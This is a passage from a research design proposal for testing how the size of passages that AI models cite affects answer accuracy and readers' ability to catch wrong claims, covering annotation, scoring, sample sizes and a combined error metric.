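Software can widen a citation by showing the text around it, but narrowing one takes another model, which may pick the wrong sentences. Researchers should use the same narrowing model in every row and score its mistakes separately. Otherwise, they could blame the passage size for the narrowing model's mistakes.

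Annotators should mark the evidence each question requires before any model answers it. The set should include questions that need one sentence, several neighbouring sentences, or separate documents, such as the one about the coup in Kinshasa, and some that ask for a summary. Sorting questions by the evidence they require is better than sorting by how much a model cites, because passage size affects how much it cites. It also keeps statements that cite a single sentence, which were among the 22% that the passage-size experiment left out of its main comparison.

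Each model should answer the same questions with each passage size and once without citing. Models should be allowed to cite ranges, and a range should count the same as a passage of equal length. A second set of runs should keep the answers fixed and add citations afterwards, to separate the difficulty of choosing evidence from the difficulty of writing and citing at the same time.

Researchers should score correctness against reference answers and support against the original sources, calculating precision by sentence. They could also test whether an answer depends on the evidence it cites. *CUE-R* (Jain and Vedam, 2026) does this by removing, replacing or duplicating individual pieces of evidence and measuring how the model's behaviour changes.

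The researchers should randomly assign readers to the combinations and ask them to accept or reject claims without telling them how many are wrong. The wrong claims should include real mistakes by the models as well as planted ones, because planted errors may be easier to spot. Some errors should be visible in the cited sentence, some only in a neighbouring sentence and some only in another document. A few should be overstatements like those in ForceBench. For each claim, the researchers should record how long the reader took, whether the reader accepted the claim, and whether it was right and supported.

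The main experiment should show the evidence beside the claim. If people had to click a link to see it, the experiment would mostly compare those who click with those who don't. A smaller group should see ordinary links, to measure how much of the benefit remains when people can ignore the sources.

Comparing displays requires a fairly large number of people. If readers miss 30% of wrong claims with one display and 40% with another, a study needs about 350 judgements of wrong claims per display to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If each person judges five wrong claims, comparing the three displays takes about 210 people, and comparing all nine combinations takes about 640. The real numbers would be somewhat higher because judgements by the same person aren't independent. Nguyen and colleagues tested two displays with 63 people.

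**Results.** The most useful single figure is the number of wrong claims that get past the reader, which depends on both the model and the person:

wrong claims accepted per 1,000 = 1,000 × share of claims that are wrong × share of wrong claims that readers miss

Suppose, using invented figures, that 10% of claims are wrong when a model cites single sentences, and readers miss 30% of those errors. Readers would then accept 30 wrong claims per 1,000. If the model cites paragraphs instead, and only 8% of claims are wrong but readers miss 40% of the errors, they would accept 32. Measuring only the model's accuracy would favour paragraphs, and measuring only how well readers catch errors would favour sentences, although the two designs are almost equally safe.

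This figure shouldn't replace the others. A design could let few errors through because readers reject nearly everything or spend ten minutes on each claim. The researchers should publish correctness, support, checking time, missed errors and rejected correct claims for all nine combinations, and identify the trade-off frontier. They should do this for each kind of claim, since an average could hide a benefit for simple facts and a loss for synthesis.

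Different results would support different conclusions:

| Result | Conclusion it would support |
|---|---|
| Single-sentence citations reduce correctness or support, even with fixed answers and ranges | Citing in small units has a real cost for the model |
| The loss disappears when the model can cite ranges or adds citations afterwards | The citation format caused the loss, and designers can avoid it |
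| People who see only the supporting sentences are faster and miss no more errors | Short citations give readers the better checking they promise |
| People who see only the supporting sentences are faster but miss more errors | Short citations save time by making checks less thorough |
| Long passages for the model and short ones for the reader do at least as well as every other combination on all measures | Designers don't have to choose between the model and the reader |
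| Every combination that improves support or correctness makes readers slower or less accurate | There is a true trade-off, at least among the designs tested |

Earlier experiments used a high share of wrong claims, and people who keep finding errors may stay more alert than they would with a product that is usually right. But if only 5% of claims were wrong, each person would have to judge 100 claims to see five errors. A practical compromise is to run most of the study with a high error rate, then retest two or three of the best designs at a lower, realistic rate to see whether their ranking holds.
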